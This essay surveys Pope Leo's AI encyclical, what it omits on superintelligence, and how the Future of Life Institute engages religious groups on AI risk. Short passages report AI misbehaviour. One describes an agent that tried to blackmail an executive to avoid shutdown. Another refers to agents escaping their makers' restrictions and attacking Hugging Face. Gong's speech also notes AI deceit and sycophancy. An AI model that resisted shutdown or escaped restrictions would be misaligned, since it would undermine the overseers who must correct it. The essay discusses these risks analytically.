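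Leo's most unusual demand is that people should "disarm" AI. In paragraph 110, he says this means freeing it from a competitive mentality that is economic and intellectual as well as military, and that drives "a race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets". It also means denying that technical power gives anyone the right to govern, ending monopolies, and preventing technology from dominating humanity. He insists that it does not mean rejecting technology. Just Tech's *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI* likewise describes disarming AI as giving up domination in the pursuit of geopolitical or commercial power. Leo names no AI system that a company would have to dismantle or leave unbuilt, whereas a country that disarms gives up specific weapons that inspectors can count.

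Paragraphs 115 to 117 are about transhumanism, the hope of improving people through technology, and posthumanism, which in its radical forms is the hope of a new stage of evolution beyond humanity. Leo thinks these ideas influence some centres of technological power. He objects that once people see the human being as something to perfect or surpass, they find it easier to accept that some lives are worth less, and to justify "necessary sacrifices" by the weak. In paragraph 126 he concludes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed".

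In that line, Leo is defending the human capacity for relationship and love. Out of context it could be read as a slogan against superintelligence, but he has already accepted that machines surpass people at some tasks. He is also arguing firmly against people who would like humanity to be succeeded by something better. The companies that might cause extinction by accident mostly say they want people to flourish, so his argument against posthumanism gives them no reason to stop.

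In chapter five, which is about war, Leo returns to autonomous weapons. He writes that they make war easier to start and less subject to human control, and that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable. He says people must be able to reconstruct how a military system reached a decision, the decision to use lethal force must stay under responsible human control, and countries must agree on a framework to curb the technological arms race. He also wants developers to instil values and sound judgment in AI systems "as far as possible", so he sees some use in alignment. The dangers he describes are faster wars, civilian deaths and commanders who blame the machine, but he does not discuss a weapon that turns against the side that built it.

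### What the encyclical omits

Leo does not use the words "superintelligence", "artificial general intelligence" or "extinction" anywhere in the 245 paragraphs. He mentions survival when discussing family incomes and the infrastructure that civilians need in wartime. He uses "existential" to describe a kind of dignity and the margins of society. His one reference to weapons "capable of destroying all of humanity", in paragraph 194, is to nuclear arms.

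The footnotes suggest that the omission was deliberate. In his passage on AI weapons, Leo cites paragraphs 99 and 103 of *Antiqua et Nova*, which come just before and just after the passage on existential risk. Whoever picked these references had almost certainly read that passage. Leo also cites paragraphs 44 and 45 to support a point about accountability, but he doesn't repeat paragraph 45's warning about diminishing control.

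Earlier teaching still stands, however, when an encyclical leaves it out. Leo writes that he does not intend a comprehensive treatment of AI because "authoritative contributions already exist", and he lists *Antiqua et Nova* first among them. Catholics who want official teaching on extinction can still cite paragraph 101 of *Antiqua et Nova*, although in fairness they should also cite paragraph 102.

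Levin, in *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*, was surprised that the encyclical did not explicitly mention AGI or catastrophic risk, since the 2025 note had covered both. He thought another encyclical would soon be necessary, ideally before AGI arrived. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTMH*, a long running summary of the text on his blog, was glad that Leo took AI seriously but criticised the same omission.

*What the Pope got wrong*, published in Transformer, which Shakeel Hashim edits, was harsher. It compared the encyclical with the 2025 note and with Paolo Benanti's essay on superintelligence, and judged Leo's language "soft" beside them. It suggested that the head of an AI company would be happy to be lectured about data sovereignty and water consumption. The comparison makes the earlier texts seem stronger than they are. Benanti's essay is one friar's opinion, and the officials behind the note treated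 extinction as theoretical and less pressing than misuse. Not every company would be happy with Leo's lecture, either, because he wants common ownership of some data, independent oversight and an end to monopolies, all of which could cost AI companies a great deal of money.

The Verge Today's *Pope ai encyclical tech industry reactions* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, who had also criticised the 2025 call for a prohibition, as wishing that the text were "less enamored" of the usual talking points of academics and civil society. Ball and Transformer both found Leo's concerns too conventional, though they would probably disagree about what Leo should have written instead.

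### Why Leo left it out

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gave the fullest criticism in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*. He praised paragraphs 98 and 107 and hoped that the Church would join an alliance against reckless AI companies. But he called the lack of any discussion of a misaligned superintelligence "bizarre" in such a wide-ranging document. In his view, the omission implies that the risk is too remote or speculative to deserve serious attention.

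Häggström conjectures that the reason lies in paragraph 99. If AI only imitates intelligence, it may seem to follow that AI could never challenge humanity's place at the top. He compares this with some secular critics' argument that a language model can't be intelligent because it just predicts the next word. He replies that the human brain produces intelligence even though it consists of particles that understand nothing. He grants that a pope, unlike these critics, can respond that people also have immortal souls, as Catholics believe. Häggström thinks this is mistaken but coherent.

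He is right that paragraphs 98 and 99 are in tension, since it is odd to say that nobody knows what happens inside these systems and then to say confidently that they understand nothing. Leo could reply that he infers this from what AI lacks, not from how it works inside. In paragraph 99 he says it lacks the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom. If understanding requires all of that, machines without bodies or relationships obviously don't have it. But then we can't tell from the claim what they can do, since a chess program understands nothing in this sense and still beats the best human players.

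It would therefore be wrong to infer that AI is not dangerous because it does not understand, and there is little evidence that Leo did so. *Antiqua et Nova* also denies that AI can think, yet a few dozen pages later it says that existential risk demands serious attention. Leo himself told journalists in September 2026 that AI must never become able to destroy humanity, and a month later he was still describing machines as tools. At most, paragraph 99 made existential risk easier to leave out.

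A reader of the copy of *RTMH* on the forum LessWrong proposed another hidden assumption. The reader argued that because Christians expect Christ to return, the end of humanity has to fit that story, and an AI takeover fits it less well than a nuclear war. The same evidence counts against this guess, because neither the officials in 2025 nor Leo in September seemed to find the idea of AI destroying humanity incompatible with their faith.

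Judging by the letter itself, I think more ordinary explanations are more likely than either. Leo wanted neither to encourage "naïve enthusiasms" nor to "fuel unfounded fears", and he could have thought that including a prediction experts dispute would do the latter. He preferred to leave very specific questions to experts. He also expected statements about AI to become outdated quickly, which is a good reason not to base an encyclical on a system that does not exist. He signed the letter two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, when the danger was easier to treat as speculation.

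Häggström also claims that AI very probably wrote large parts of the encyclical. He considers the evidence overwhelming and cites two short reports, one of which names Anthropic's Claude as the most likely model. The claim should be treated with some caution, because formal prose written by many people can resemble a chatbot's. It matters to anyone who fears that AI might influence what people decide about AI, but it doesn't affect the letter's authority, which comes from the pope's signature.

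### The case for writing about something else

Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, thinks Leo has his priorities right. In *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, he argues that technology executives, defence strategists and wealthy foundations have filled the American debate with "theoretical 'existential risk'". He writes that over ten years organisations close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, have put billions of dollars into preventing a hypothetical rogue superintelligence. Citing the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, he says this leaves a gap in practical policy, and that lawmakers who spend their hearings on runaway AI neglect biased algorithms, stolen intellectual property and lost jobs.

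Jensen's description of those neglected harms is the best part of his case. Software now helps decide who gets a loan, a job or medical treatment, and people it rejects often can't question the decision or appeal. Workers lose skills when they rely on machines to think for them. Forged images and recordings make it hard to know what to believe. These harms are happening now and they accumulate, though none of them looks like an apocalypse. He wants the government to pay for better tests of how AI models behave, trace the minerals in electronic devices to expose forced labour, and rebuild the institutions that counter disinformation.

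Jensen's claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is harder to assess. It assumes that attention to one comes at the expense of the other, and he offers no figures on how Congress divides its time. Some of his own proposals would serve both causes, since better tests of AI models in national security would interest anyone worried about loss of control. Even if talk of extinction did crowd out other work, the risk could still be real. How much attention it deserves depends on how likely it is, and Jensen does not discuss the likelihood beyond calling the risk "science fiction". Since the attack on Hugging Face, that phrase no longer fairly describes AI agents escaping their makers' restrictions, though it may still prove fair for extinction.

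Jensen also credits Leo with recognising that the immediate threat is not "a sentient supercomputer" but a "culture of power". Leo does write of a "culture of power", though mainly about war and relations between states. The phrase "a sentient supercomputer" is Jensen's. Leo does not say that superintelligence poses no threat, but Jensen and Häggström both treat his silence as a judgment that the risk is remote, which Jensen approves of and Häggström does not.

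The better argument for Leo's emphasis is that concentrated power is the root problem and extinction is one of its possible results. Leo observes that private companies, often with more resources than governments, now drive technology, and that small groups can use it to shape what people buy, read and vote for. If those groups race towards superintelligence, they do so because they want to dominate and nobody can make them stop. A public with real power over the companies could refuse to let them race, and could also protect itself against surveillance, manipulation and monopoly. On this view, Leo is already working against extinction when he attacks the concentration of power, and he doesn't have to settle how likely extinction is.

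Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, lent this view some support at the launch of the encyclical on 25 May. *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot govern alone* (Wagman, 2026) quotes him as acknowledging that AI companies work under "incentives and constraints that can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". *Pope Leo warns of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical* (Shafiabady, von Guttner Sporzynski and Cornish) adds that he accepted the need for outside moral guidance. Anthropic stood to gain from the occasion. According to The Verge Today, it had spent months in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military AI, and a link with the Vatican could improve its standing and give it a voice in future Vatican advice. Still, executives don't often admit in public that their incentives may lead them to act wrongly.

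Häggström found the address extremely polite, but he also thought Olah was hinting that paragraph 99 is wrong to claim that AI models understand nothing. Olah's doubts would carry some weight, because he is known for studying what goes on inside these models, which paragraph 98 describes as unknown.

The argument from concentrated power explains why companies take the risk, but sharing that power would not eliminate it. A democratic government, or a consortium of a hundred governments, could build a superintelligence with full public support and still lose control of it if nobody knew how to control one. Breaking up the companies might slow the race by removing the power they compete for, or speed it up by adding competitors.

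### Whether the encyclical supports restraint anyway

Paragraph 106 partly supports the Associated Press's reading of the encyclical as a call for a slowdown. Leo defends a slower pace in *adopting* AI there, which need not slow development, since a hospital could wait five years before buying an AI system while the laboratory that made it trained five more. But if the problem is, as he argues, that technology grows faster than safeguards, slower development would help at least as much as slower adoption. Paragraph 107 is also broader, because politics that can slow "things" down could presumably slow development too.

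Other passages in Leo's letter would be more useful to a Catholic who wanted to argue for a prohibition. In paragraph 97 he wants human intelligence to always guide technical innovation and set its limits, which would be impossible with a system that had escaped human control. In paragraph 110 he rejects the race for more powerful algorithms, and in paragraph 185 he attributes the race for ever more powerful technologies to "a dehumanizing ambition". Near the end he writes that technology does not follow a predetermined path, which answers people who say that superintelligence is inevitable.

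In the strongest passage, paragraph 198, Leo writes that it is not permissible to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. He is discussing war, but the principle doesn't depend on war. A superintelligence that nobody could correct or switch off would constantly make irreversible decisions, and its builders would have entrusted it with them. Anyone who accepts Leo's principle and believes that nobody can control a superintelligence should conclude that nobody may build one.

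The second belief is not in the encyclical. A Catholic who agreed with Yann LeCun that engineers will find ways to control such systems could accept everything Leo wrote and still see no need for a prohibition. The 2025 appeal to Leo does include that belief. His encyclical provides a moral basis for the appeal's demand for a halt, but leaves the factual dispute about control to the experts.

Some of what Leo asks for would even make a prohibition harder to enforce. In paragraph 109 he calls for universal access to AI technologies and questions a distribution of power in which some people can train AI models and others are merely subject to them. Spreading that power would counter a monopoly, because more people could build systems that suit their own languages and needs. But it makes much less sense if the danger is a machine that nobody can control, because each new group able to train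 the most powerful models is another that might build one. Inspectors enforcing a ban would also have many more groups to monitor than they would today.

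## Engagement in other faiths and regions, and the Future of Life Institute's part in it

Unlike the Vatican, most religious bodies have no departments that can write about AI. Several have taken up the subject with help from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. FLI has helped to run meetings of Nigerian Christians and Muslims, African bishops, Hindus and Latter-day Saints. It has also published religious thinkers and funded religious projects. FLI had a firm view on superintelligence before it approached any of these groups, so what they say about AI may partly reflect FLI's view.

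### FLI's programme on traditional religions

About 84 percent of the world's people follow a traditional religion, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, yet religions are "largely absent from strategic AI discussions". FLI concludes that a small and very unrepresentative group is making momentous decisions for everyone else. FLI's claim is more modest than the Holy See Press Office's claim for the Rome Call, because FLI complains only that believers are missing and doesn't claim that anyone speaks for them. Strictly speaking, religious institutions are what's missing, since many of the engineers, investors and officials who work on AI presumably belong to a religion, even if they don't represent it at work.

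FLI wants religious groups to express their own hopes and fears, but it also offers to work with them to "resist the harms". These aims could conflict if a group were hopeful about AGI. Will Jones, who leads the programme, has pursued both through guest essays, events and grants. The first workshops took place in Cambridge and Washington in July 2024. That October, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, urged the Catholic Church at a Vatican forum to draw a clear line between helpful tools and AGI. In its summary, FLI describes pursuing AGI as the "hubristic pursuit of a digital god". FLI draws the same line for secular audiences, usually without the religious language.

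The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Request for Proposals on religious projects* offered the grants for projects "tackling the challenges posed by the AGI race". Applicants who thought there was no such race, or who welcomed it, would have had trouble fitting that description. Technion's *Religious projects (including research) tackling the challenges posed by the AGI race* (2026), a notice for staff at the Israeli university, suggested that most requests would be for about $100,000 to $150,000. FLI reports that the winners come from several continents and most major religions.

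Under a separate grant scheme, FLI supported a joint project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, and AI and Faith, a network of believers who work on technology. The institute announced the project in *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025), eight days after FLI launched its call for a prohibition. The partners planned lessons, discussion guides, short videos and reading lists for clergy, plus a website listing ways for congregations to comment on public policy. They chose to begin with non-denominational evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle, because both groups live close to the technology industry. By March 2026 they had a steering committee of thirteen experts in computing, philosophy, theology and policy, according to the institute's *Meet the Religious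 Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026).

The launch announcement does not mention superintelligence or extinction. The partners worry about manipulation, which they think could do particular harm in religious communities, and about people whose values companies ignore when they build AI. A pastor could teach the whole course without deciding whether anyone should build a superintelligence, although he might become more willing to listen to people who oppose it.

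### Abuja, Nairobi and Haridwar

FLI helped organise a meeting in Abuja from 19 to 21 November 2024 for leaders from the Christian Council of Nigeria, a group of Protestant churches, and Jama'atu Nasril Islam, an umbrella body for Nigerian Muslims. Their communiqué, as the Nigerian Tribune reported it, describes AI as "value-neutral", with effects that depend on how people govern and use it. The leaders admitted that their communities knew too little about AI and complained that policymakers rarely consulted them. They recommended training, a bigger role in regulation, and government money for things like computerised school exams. They also wanted to ensure that technology did not take God's place in society. The Tribune's report contains nothing about extinction or machines escaping human control.

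Five months later, on 17 April 2025, the same two bodies went much further. JNI's secretary-general, Khalid Aliyu, read a statement in Kaduna for a new Nigerian Religious Coalition on Artificial Intelligence. According to the Nigerian Tribune's *JNI, CCN seek involvement of religious bodies for AI development in Nigeria*, the coalition wanted to "prohibit uncontrollable Artificial General Intelligence" that would disempower workers, damage human relationships or reduce human agency. It also warned against treating AI as an idol and predicted "widespread, unprecedented chaos" if religious leaders did not guide people through the changes.

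The coalition's call came six months before FLI's own and was stricter in one respect, because it covered AGI, which FLI's text does not. How strict it was depends on what the coalition meant by "uncontrollable". If it meant that all AGI is uncontrollable, it wanted to ban the technology. If it meant only AGI that turns out to be uncontrollable, a company could continue by claiming to have its system under control. The coalition's reasons concern work, relationships and agency, and it did not mention extinction.

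Both the Tribune and *Religious coalition seeks retrospection on questions around AI* (2025), a News Agency of Nigeria report, list FLI as a member of the coalition alongside the two religious bodies. Radio Nigeria's *Religious Coalition Calls for Ethical AI Governance, Inclusion in Nigeria’s Policy Framework* describes the coalition as a partnership between the two religious bodies, supported by FLI. If FLI was a member, an American campaign group helped to issue the demand. The Abuja communiqué did not point towards a ban on AGI, so the idea most likely came from FLI. But JNI's secretary-general read the demand out in public as his own organisation's position, which gives it more institutional weight than a guest essay by a Muslim academic.

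The coalition's later work has been closer to the Abuja communiqué. It trained journalists in Lagos and Port Harcourt, again with FLI. Kolade Fadahunsi, who directs the Christian Council's Institute of Church and Society, complained in Lagos that Nigeria's 2024 national AI strategy had largely excluded religious groups. AllAfrica's *Faith Leaders Demand Strict Ai Laws to Protect Human Dignity* reports that in March 2026 the council's general secretary, Evans Onyemara, asked for laws on AI and warned against relying on foreign technology that doesn't suit Nigeria's values or needs. He wanted Nigerians to help create their own AI. Nigeria buys its AI from abroad and no Nigerian company is close to building superintelligence, so reliance on unsuitable foreign technology is the more immediate problem there.

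Fadahunsi also helped to introduce the Nairobi meeting of 8 and 9 July 2025, where the All Africa Conference of Churches (AACC), a continent-wide fellowship, brought together 25 church leaders. The AACC's *AACC and Future of Life Institute host faith leaders to a consultation* (2025) reports that Jones began with the benefits of AI for health, education, democracy and the climate, then warned against AGI. The dangers he listed included concentrated power, social disruption, unstable relations between countries, "catastrophic events" and the loss of human agency.

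Jones raised the subject of catastrophe in Nairobi, but the African church leaders quoted afterwards didn't return to it. Lydia Neshangwe, the conference's president, gave a biblical reflection on seeking God's wisdom and on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become fully human through one another. Fidon Mwombeki, its general secretary, spoke of moral implications and "the integrity and dignity of creation". A bishop from Lesotho called the moment a *kairos*, a time that demands a decision. The participants hoped to set up a way for African church leaders to give moral guidance on AI, but the conference's account mentions no agreement to oppose AGI.

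The Haridwar meeting of 16 September 2025 was much larger and more official. Chinmay Pandya, a leader of the Hindu movement All World Gayatri Pariwar, hosted it with FLI at his university in northern India, as a lead-up to the Indian government's 2026 AI summit. All World Gayatri Pariwar's *Pre Summit Event AI Impact Summit 2026 Dev Sanskriti Vishwavidyalya* reports more than 200 experts from over 20 countries. Attendees included Jones, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the head of India's national AI programme, and Om Birla, the speaker of the lower house of India's parliament. Stuart Russell also attended, days after helping to write the appeal to Pope Leo.

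Russell's presence makes it quite possible that somebody discussed extinction, but it is not among the host's key points, which are mostly hopeful. Participants wanted AI to spread India's ancient wisdom, improve farming and schools, and work within ethical and spiritual "guardrails" and global rules. Garhwal Post's *AI must always serve humanity* reports Birla's warning that AI must not become a tool for controlling human beings. That warning concerns people using AI to control others, rather than AI that nobody can control. In its own summary, Dev Sanskriti Vishwavidyalaya, the host university, cautioned that without ethics and spirituality AI's power "may remain incomplete", whereas people who fear superintelligence worry that AI will become too powerful.

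### Latter-day Saints in Rome and Salt Lake City

Gerrit Gong, one of the twelve apostles who help lead the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, spoke at the Rome summit on 21 October 2025, the day before FLI launched its call. In *Faith, Respect, and Moral Compass in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Gong, 2025), he objects to a "winner takes all" race that concentrates information, money and technology in a few companies. He compares the age of AI to the myths of Prometheus and Icarus and to the Tower of Babel, whose builders, in one Jewish reading, wept more over a broken brick than over a dead worker.

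Gong accepts that people may achieve AGI or superintelligence, and answers those who would call it godlike: "God is God. AI is not and cannot be God." This addresses whether anyone should worship a superintelligence, but not whether it would be safe. Elsewhere in the speech, he comes closer to the technical worry when he says that AI systems remain "black boxes" and can show "a will to power, sycophancy, deceit, and narcissism", perhaps because they learn from human examples. Safety researchers look for deceit and power-seeking for much the same reason, but Gong does not ask what would happen if people could not correct such a system.

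Gong also described the summit's tool for grading how AI models treat religion, which he called the Faith and Ethics AI Evaluation. It checks whether answers are faithful to each tradition, accurate, suitable for children, aware of other beliefs, centred on people and available in many languages. He did not explain the seventh criterion, "resistant to deluge", in the body of the speech. The testers would publish rankings but keep some questions secret, so that companies could not train their models to pass. Gong said Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities were in talks about the project. He also mentioned discussions about testing it with independent evaluators such as METR.

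The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2025) reported Gong's view that accurate portrayals of faith are "a public necessity". He has a good case, because many people now ask chatbots what a religion teaches, and believers have good reason to want the answers to be right. But these tests would measure a model's knowledge, not the behaviour that makes loss of control dangerous. A system could explain the Ten Commandments perfectly and still ignore them. Gong also hopes the evaluation will help developers embed a "moral compass" in AI, which is a form of alignment. To test for that, evaluators would need to watch how models behave when they could gain by cheating.

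Two weeks later, on 3 and 4 November, Gong spoke again in Salt Lake City, at a meeting in the Church Office Building where Latter-day Saint scholars, artists, technologists and leaders discussed how Latter-day Saints might respond to AI risks "within a theological framework". The other speakers included the scholar Terryl Givens and the theologian Kim Clark. Organized Intelligence, a new group supported by FLI, coordinated the event, and Jones welcomed the attendees. FLI's brief account doesn't specify which risks the speakers discussed and records no joint statement. An apostle's presence shows that senior leaders take the subject seriously, but lending a building doesn't mean the Church has endorsed FLI's position.

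### Jewish and Muslim arguments

David Zvi Kalman, who studies Judaism and technology at the Shalom Hartman Institute, complains in an FLI guest essay that religious thinking about AI is slow and mostly repeats what everybody already believes (*On AI, Jewish Thought Has Something Distinct to Say*, 2024). He argues that a faith that forbids people to exploit the weak with AI offends nobody but also adds nothing. He therefore looks for places where Jews might disagree with others.

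One is the image of God. As Kalman reads them, Southern Baptists attribute it to biological humans, including embryos, and deny personhood to every possible machine. He thinks Jewish tradition considers both biology and behaviour and allows degrees of personhood in borderline cases. He therefore argues that people should consider giving some level of personhood to machines that present themselves as people. Otherwise, he fears, people will start to look down on any human ability that a machine can match, and then on the humans who have it. He admits that valuing people by their behaviour could demean those with disabilities, so he wants to keep biology as a criterion too.

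Kalman's other argument compares alignment to the Bible's account of God and humanity. God makes creatures in his own image, gives them a law and watches them break it. Developers face the same difficulty with their creation, so what they call "the alignment problem" is, for Jews, "all of history". If God's instructions did not make people obey, engineers should not expect to write perfect ones. The argument supports the claim that nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence. The comparison may also understate the danger, because a disobedient superintelligence might destroy its makers, which humans could never do to God. Kalman asks developers to feel "real trepidation" and to take extreme care, but he does not ask them to stop, and he does not discuss extinction.

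He stresses that Judaism is decentralised and that there is not yet a single Jewish view. Rabbis' questions are often about their own religious practice. The theological questions described in Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026) are whether rabbis may write sermons with AI and whether a chatbot can be a *havruta*, a partner for studying sacred texts. The article also reports that an executive of the New York Board of Rabbis spoke at the first gathering of the Faith-AI Covenant, an initiative to bring religious wisdom to AI companies.

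Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at Cambridge, is the industry's harshest critic among Muslim writers. His *The Future and the Artificial* (2024), also written for FLI, draws on two stories about Moses in the Qur'an. In the first, Pharaoh's sorcerers seem to turn ropes and staffs into living snakes, and this illusion of life keeps him in power. In the second, set later, a man named al-Samiri persuades the people to melt down their gold and make a calf that seems to low, and they worship it. Chaudhary compares the gold to the books, art and ideas that companies turn into training data, and the lowing to the fluent but empty speech of chatbots.

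In both stories the made thing is lifeless, and the harm comes from the people who use it or bow to it. Chaudhary sees AI the same way. He writes of a "fantasy of AGI" and thinks companies exaggerate what their systems are in order to gain power. The extinction argument depends on a machine being able to act against its makers, so he gives the argument little weight. Yet he wants individuals and whole communities to remain free to refuse AI without suffering for it. A community that may refuse AI in its schools and hospitals could presumably refuse superintelligence too, for reasons that don't depend on predicting what it would do.

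*Answering Divine Love*, a theological paper on Islam and superintelligence, assumes that superintelligence is approaching and will exceed people in intelligence and power. Older Sunni commentators distinguished humans from angels by their knowledge and their role as stewards of the earth. The paper argues that both distinctions will disappear. Drawing on the medieval mystic Ibn al-ʿArabī, it argues that humans are instead distinguished by their ability to respond to God's love. This is a good answer to the fear that superintelligence would make people worthless, but it does not reduce the risk that such a system would kill them.

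*Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026) takes a more practical approach, using *fiqh*, the human interpretation of Islamic law, to guide how people develop and use AI. It starts with AI that is already part of everyday life rather than with speculation about the future. The paper is scholarship, not a fatwa, and Muslims do not have to accept its conclusions.

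### Hindu and Buddhist arguments

More than a year before he hosted the Haridwar meeting, Pandya wrote an essay for FLI, *A Hindu Perspective on AI Risks and Opportunities* (Pandya, 2024), which judges AI by *dharma*, or righteous duty. In his view, AI that heals people or helps farmers can be a form of selfless service. But he holds that people grow spiritually and answer for their deeds through free choices, so a system that takes over their decisions harms them even if it decides well. He worries most that algorithms written by AI will control everything. He writes that humans "are slowly becoming irrelevant" and pictures crowds of people with no idea whether their lives make any difference.

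Of the four guest essays, his comes closest to discussing loss of control. He seems to mean the passive kind, and he fears for people's purpose, not their survival. He still ends cheerfully, quoting the founder of his movement, who wrote in 1987 that dark times should be a call to action. He thinks AI may give humanity a reason to work together as one family.

In *Why Hindus Should be AI Optimists*, a Hinduism Today article with no apparent link to FLI, Akash Katir (2026) grants that the misuse of AI could kill all of mankind, for example if autonomous weapons escalated a war within minutes or terrorists used AI to design a contagious disease. He considers such a catastrophe "profoundly unlikely" because, he says, the gods actively guide the world, like captains steering a ship away from icebergs. He adds that people have adapted to gunpowder, industry and nuclear weapons by building new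 institutions. He expects machines to do most human work eventually, which would leave people free to meditate.

Both of Katir's examples are about people misusing AI or putting it into weapons, so he does not consider a system that pursues a goal of its own. His history is also less comforting than he suggests, because governments responded to nuclear weapons with treaties and inspections, which campaigners for a ban on superintelligence also want. If the gods protected humanity through those treaties, a Hindu optimist could also support a treaty on superintelligence.

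Buddhist writers have concentrated on the mind. In *A Buddhist Perspective on AI* (2025), Peter Hershock, a philosopher at the East-West Center in Hawaii, distinguishes the technical "alignment problem" of making AI do what its users want from an "alignment predicament", in which AI amplifies people's conflicting and often harmful desires. For Buddhists, he explains, karma works through values and intentions, which a person can change only by learning to direct attention freely. So, he argues, companies that profit by capturing attention undermine the basis of freedom. He applies the term "existential risk" to this attention economy, and readers who know it from debates about extinction could easily misunderstand him.

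He does take the other meaning seriously elsewhere. American University's *Peter D. Hershock, East-West Center*, an announcement for one of his talks, calls "the existential risks posed by artificial superintelligence" undeniable. He planned to discuss how people might turn these risks into "evolutionary opportunities", though it is hard to imagine how extinction could become one. The announcement refers to superintelligence more clearly than the essay FLI published.

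Chris Scammell co-founded the Buddhism & AI Initiative, which has interviewed over 400 people and organisations. He was more direct at a June 2026 online seminar of the G20 Interfaith Forum, which connects religious groups with the agenda of the G20 governments. Wadsworth (2026) reports in *AI and Faith* that Scammell named human extinction and a permanent "authoritarian lock-in" of power when asked for credible worst cases.

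Scammell also gave a Buddhist explanation of why an AI system might resist being switched off. He described an experiment in which an AI agent learned that an executive planned to shut it down and, in most trials, tried to blackmail him. Buddhists teach that there is no fixed self and that people suffer because they cling to one. Scammell compared a language model to something caught in a dream, playing one character after another and mistaking the role for a self it has to defend.

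This may be a good description of a chatbot trained on human stories, in which characters usually want to live. Instrumental convergence gives a different explanation, in which a system resists shutdown because staying on helps it reach its goal, whether or not it has a sense of self. If Scammell is right, developers might reduce the danger by training models that don't identify with a character. If the other explanation is right, a machine without a sense of self would still resist shutdown if it had the wrong goal. Each explanation could be true of different systems.

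The Dalai Lama is the most prominent Buddhist to take up the subject. In October 2025 he convened more than 120 academics, scientists and policymakers for a dialogue on minds, AI and ethics. Richardson (2026), in *AI Innovation and Human Dignity*, describes its purpose as bringing contemplative study into AI and making compassion the motive for science. Her summary does not mention a position on superintelligence or extinction.

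### The G20 Interfaith Forum's list of concerns

Marianna Richardson wrote that paper for the G20 Interfaith Forum as a draft for discussion before meetings in Washington and Salt Lake City. It covers ten religious groupings in turn, so it is convenient for comparing them.

| Tradition | Main concerns in Richardson's draft | Loss of control or human survival |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic | Dignity, work, children, autonomous weapons, concentrated power | A Vatican theological commission's remark about a race towards AGI |
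| Muslim | The right to refuse AI, near-worship of machines, unreliable religious rulings | None |
| Jewish | Human agency, dignity, children, AI in war | None, beyond aligning AI with humanity's interests |
| Hindu | Fair access, welfare, sustainable growth | None |
| US Christian groups | Family, childhood, work, federal limits on state laws | Moore and Rodriguez's opposition to uncontrollable machines |
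| Eastern Orthodox | Idolatry, machines that replace human judgment | AI as a force that governs people |
| Latter-day Saint | AI as a substitute for relationships and revelation | None |
| Buddhist | Attention, consciousness, children's minds | "Existential risks", among Western-influenced Buddhists |
| Sikh | Surveillance, discrimination, economic exclusion | None |
| Shinto | Machines as sacred objects, loss of ritual and community | None |

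The word "extinction" does not appear in the draft. Richardson summarizes religious leaders' concerns as war, the environment, unequal access, young people, privacy and religious belief. Her recommendations to governments include a ban on autonomous weapons, no legal personhood for AI, a task force on children and an international standard with oversight, but not a ban on superintelligence.

Some of the entries rest on weak evidence. The Hindu entry relies on the declaration of the 2026 AI summit in India, which Richardson considers grounded in Hindu principles, but the declaration is an agreement among governments rather than a statement by a Hindu body. The Shinto entry relies partly on Audrey Tang, a Taiwanese politician, and on "dependent origination", a Buddhist idea. Richardson acknowledges that some traditions have made no formal statement and that she is reporting what individual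 members think. The absence of extinction from most rows is therefore decent evidence of what these contributors care about, but not of what hundreds of millions of Hindus or Buddhists think. The draft is also dated 9 May 2026 but summarises Leo's encyclical, which the Vatican published on 25 May, so someone probably revised it without changing the date.

FLI staff helped Richardson write the draft, and the appendix names Jones as one of three lead writers. One passage, on religions as "resilient institutions" with unmatched experience of organising communities, repeats FLI's description of its own programme almost word for word and without quotation marks. The draft also claims that Christian, Jewish, Hindu, Sikh and African religious leaders supported FLI's call to ban uncontrollable superintelligence, but it names none of them. The launch press release had named only three Christians.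 Others may have signed later, but the draft should name them because FLI's own staff helped to write this claim about FLI's support.

### How independent the religious texts are

A critic could argue that FLI recruits clergy to repeat its own opinions in religious language. The best evidence is that the calls for a ban have ties to FLI. FLI was a member or close partner of the Nigerian coalition. Tegmark took part in the group that wrote the appeal to Pope Leo. Moore launched his letter to President Trump at a Washington conference where he and Tegmark spoke on a panel that Jones moderated. The Rome joint statement comes closest to being an exception, since the American Security Foundation organised it, but its conditions closely match FLI's.

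Religious groups with no known help from FLI have mostly asked for other things. In June 2023 the World Council of Churches, a fellowship of mainly Protestant and Orthodox churches, urged governments to agree on an international standard for regulating AI. In August 2025 it brought together 45 church leaders, academics and students to discuss AI and global inequality. The All Africa Conference of Churches' *Faith Leaders Call for Ethical Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes a symposium in Berlin, which the World Council also helped to run, on digital rights and holding AI companies accountable. The African churches attended both the symposium and FLI's meeting, so they have more than one source of advice.

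The pattern has an innocent explanation too. Clergy who already distrust the industry are more likely to accept an invitation from FLI, and people who want to stop superintelligence naturally work with the main group trying to stop it. It is also not suspicious that they learned the argument from specialists, since clergy cannot find out for themselves whether engineers can control a superintelligence. The more serious problem is that they may be hearing from only one side. The published account of the Nairobi meeting mentions Jones's warning about AGI but no speaker who shared Yann LeCun's more optimistic view.

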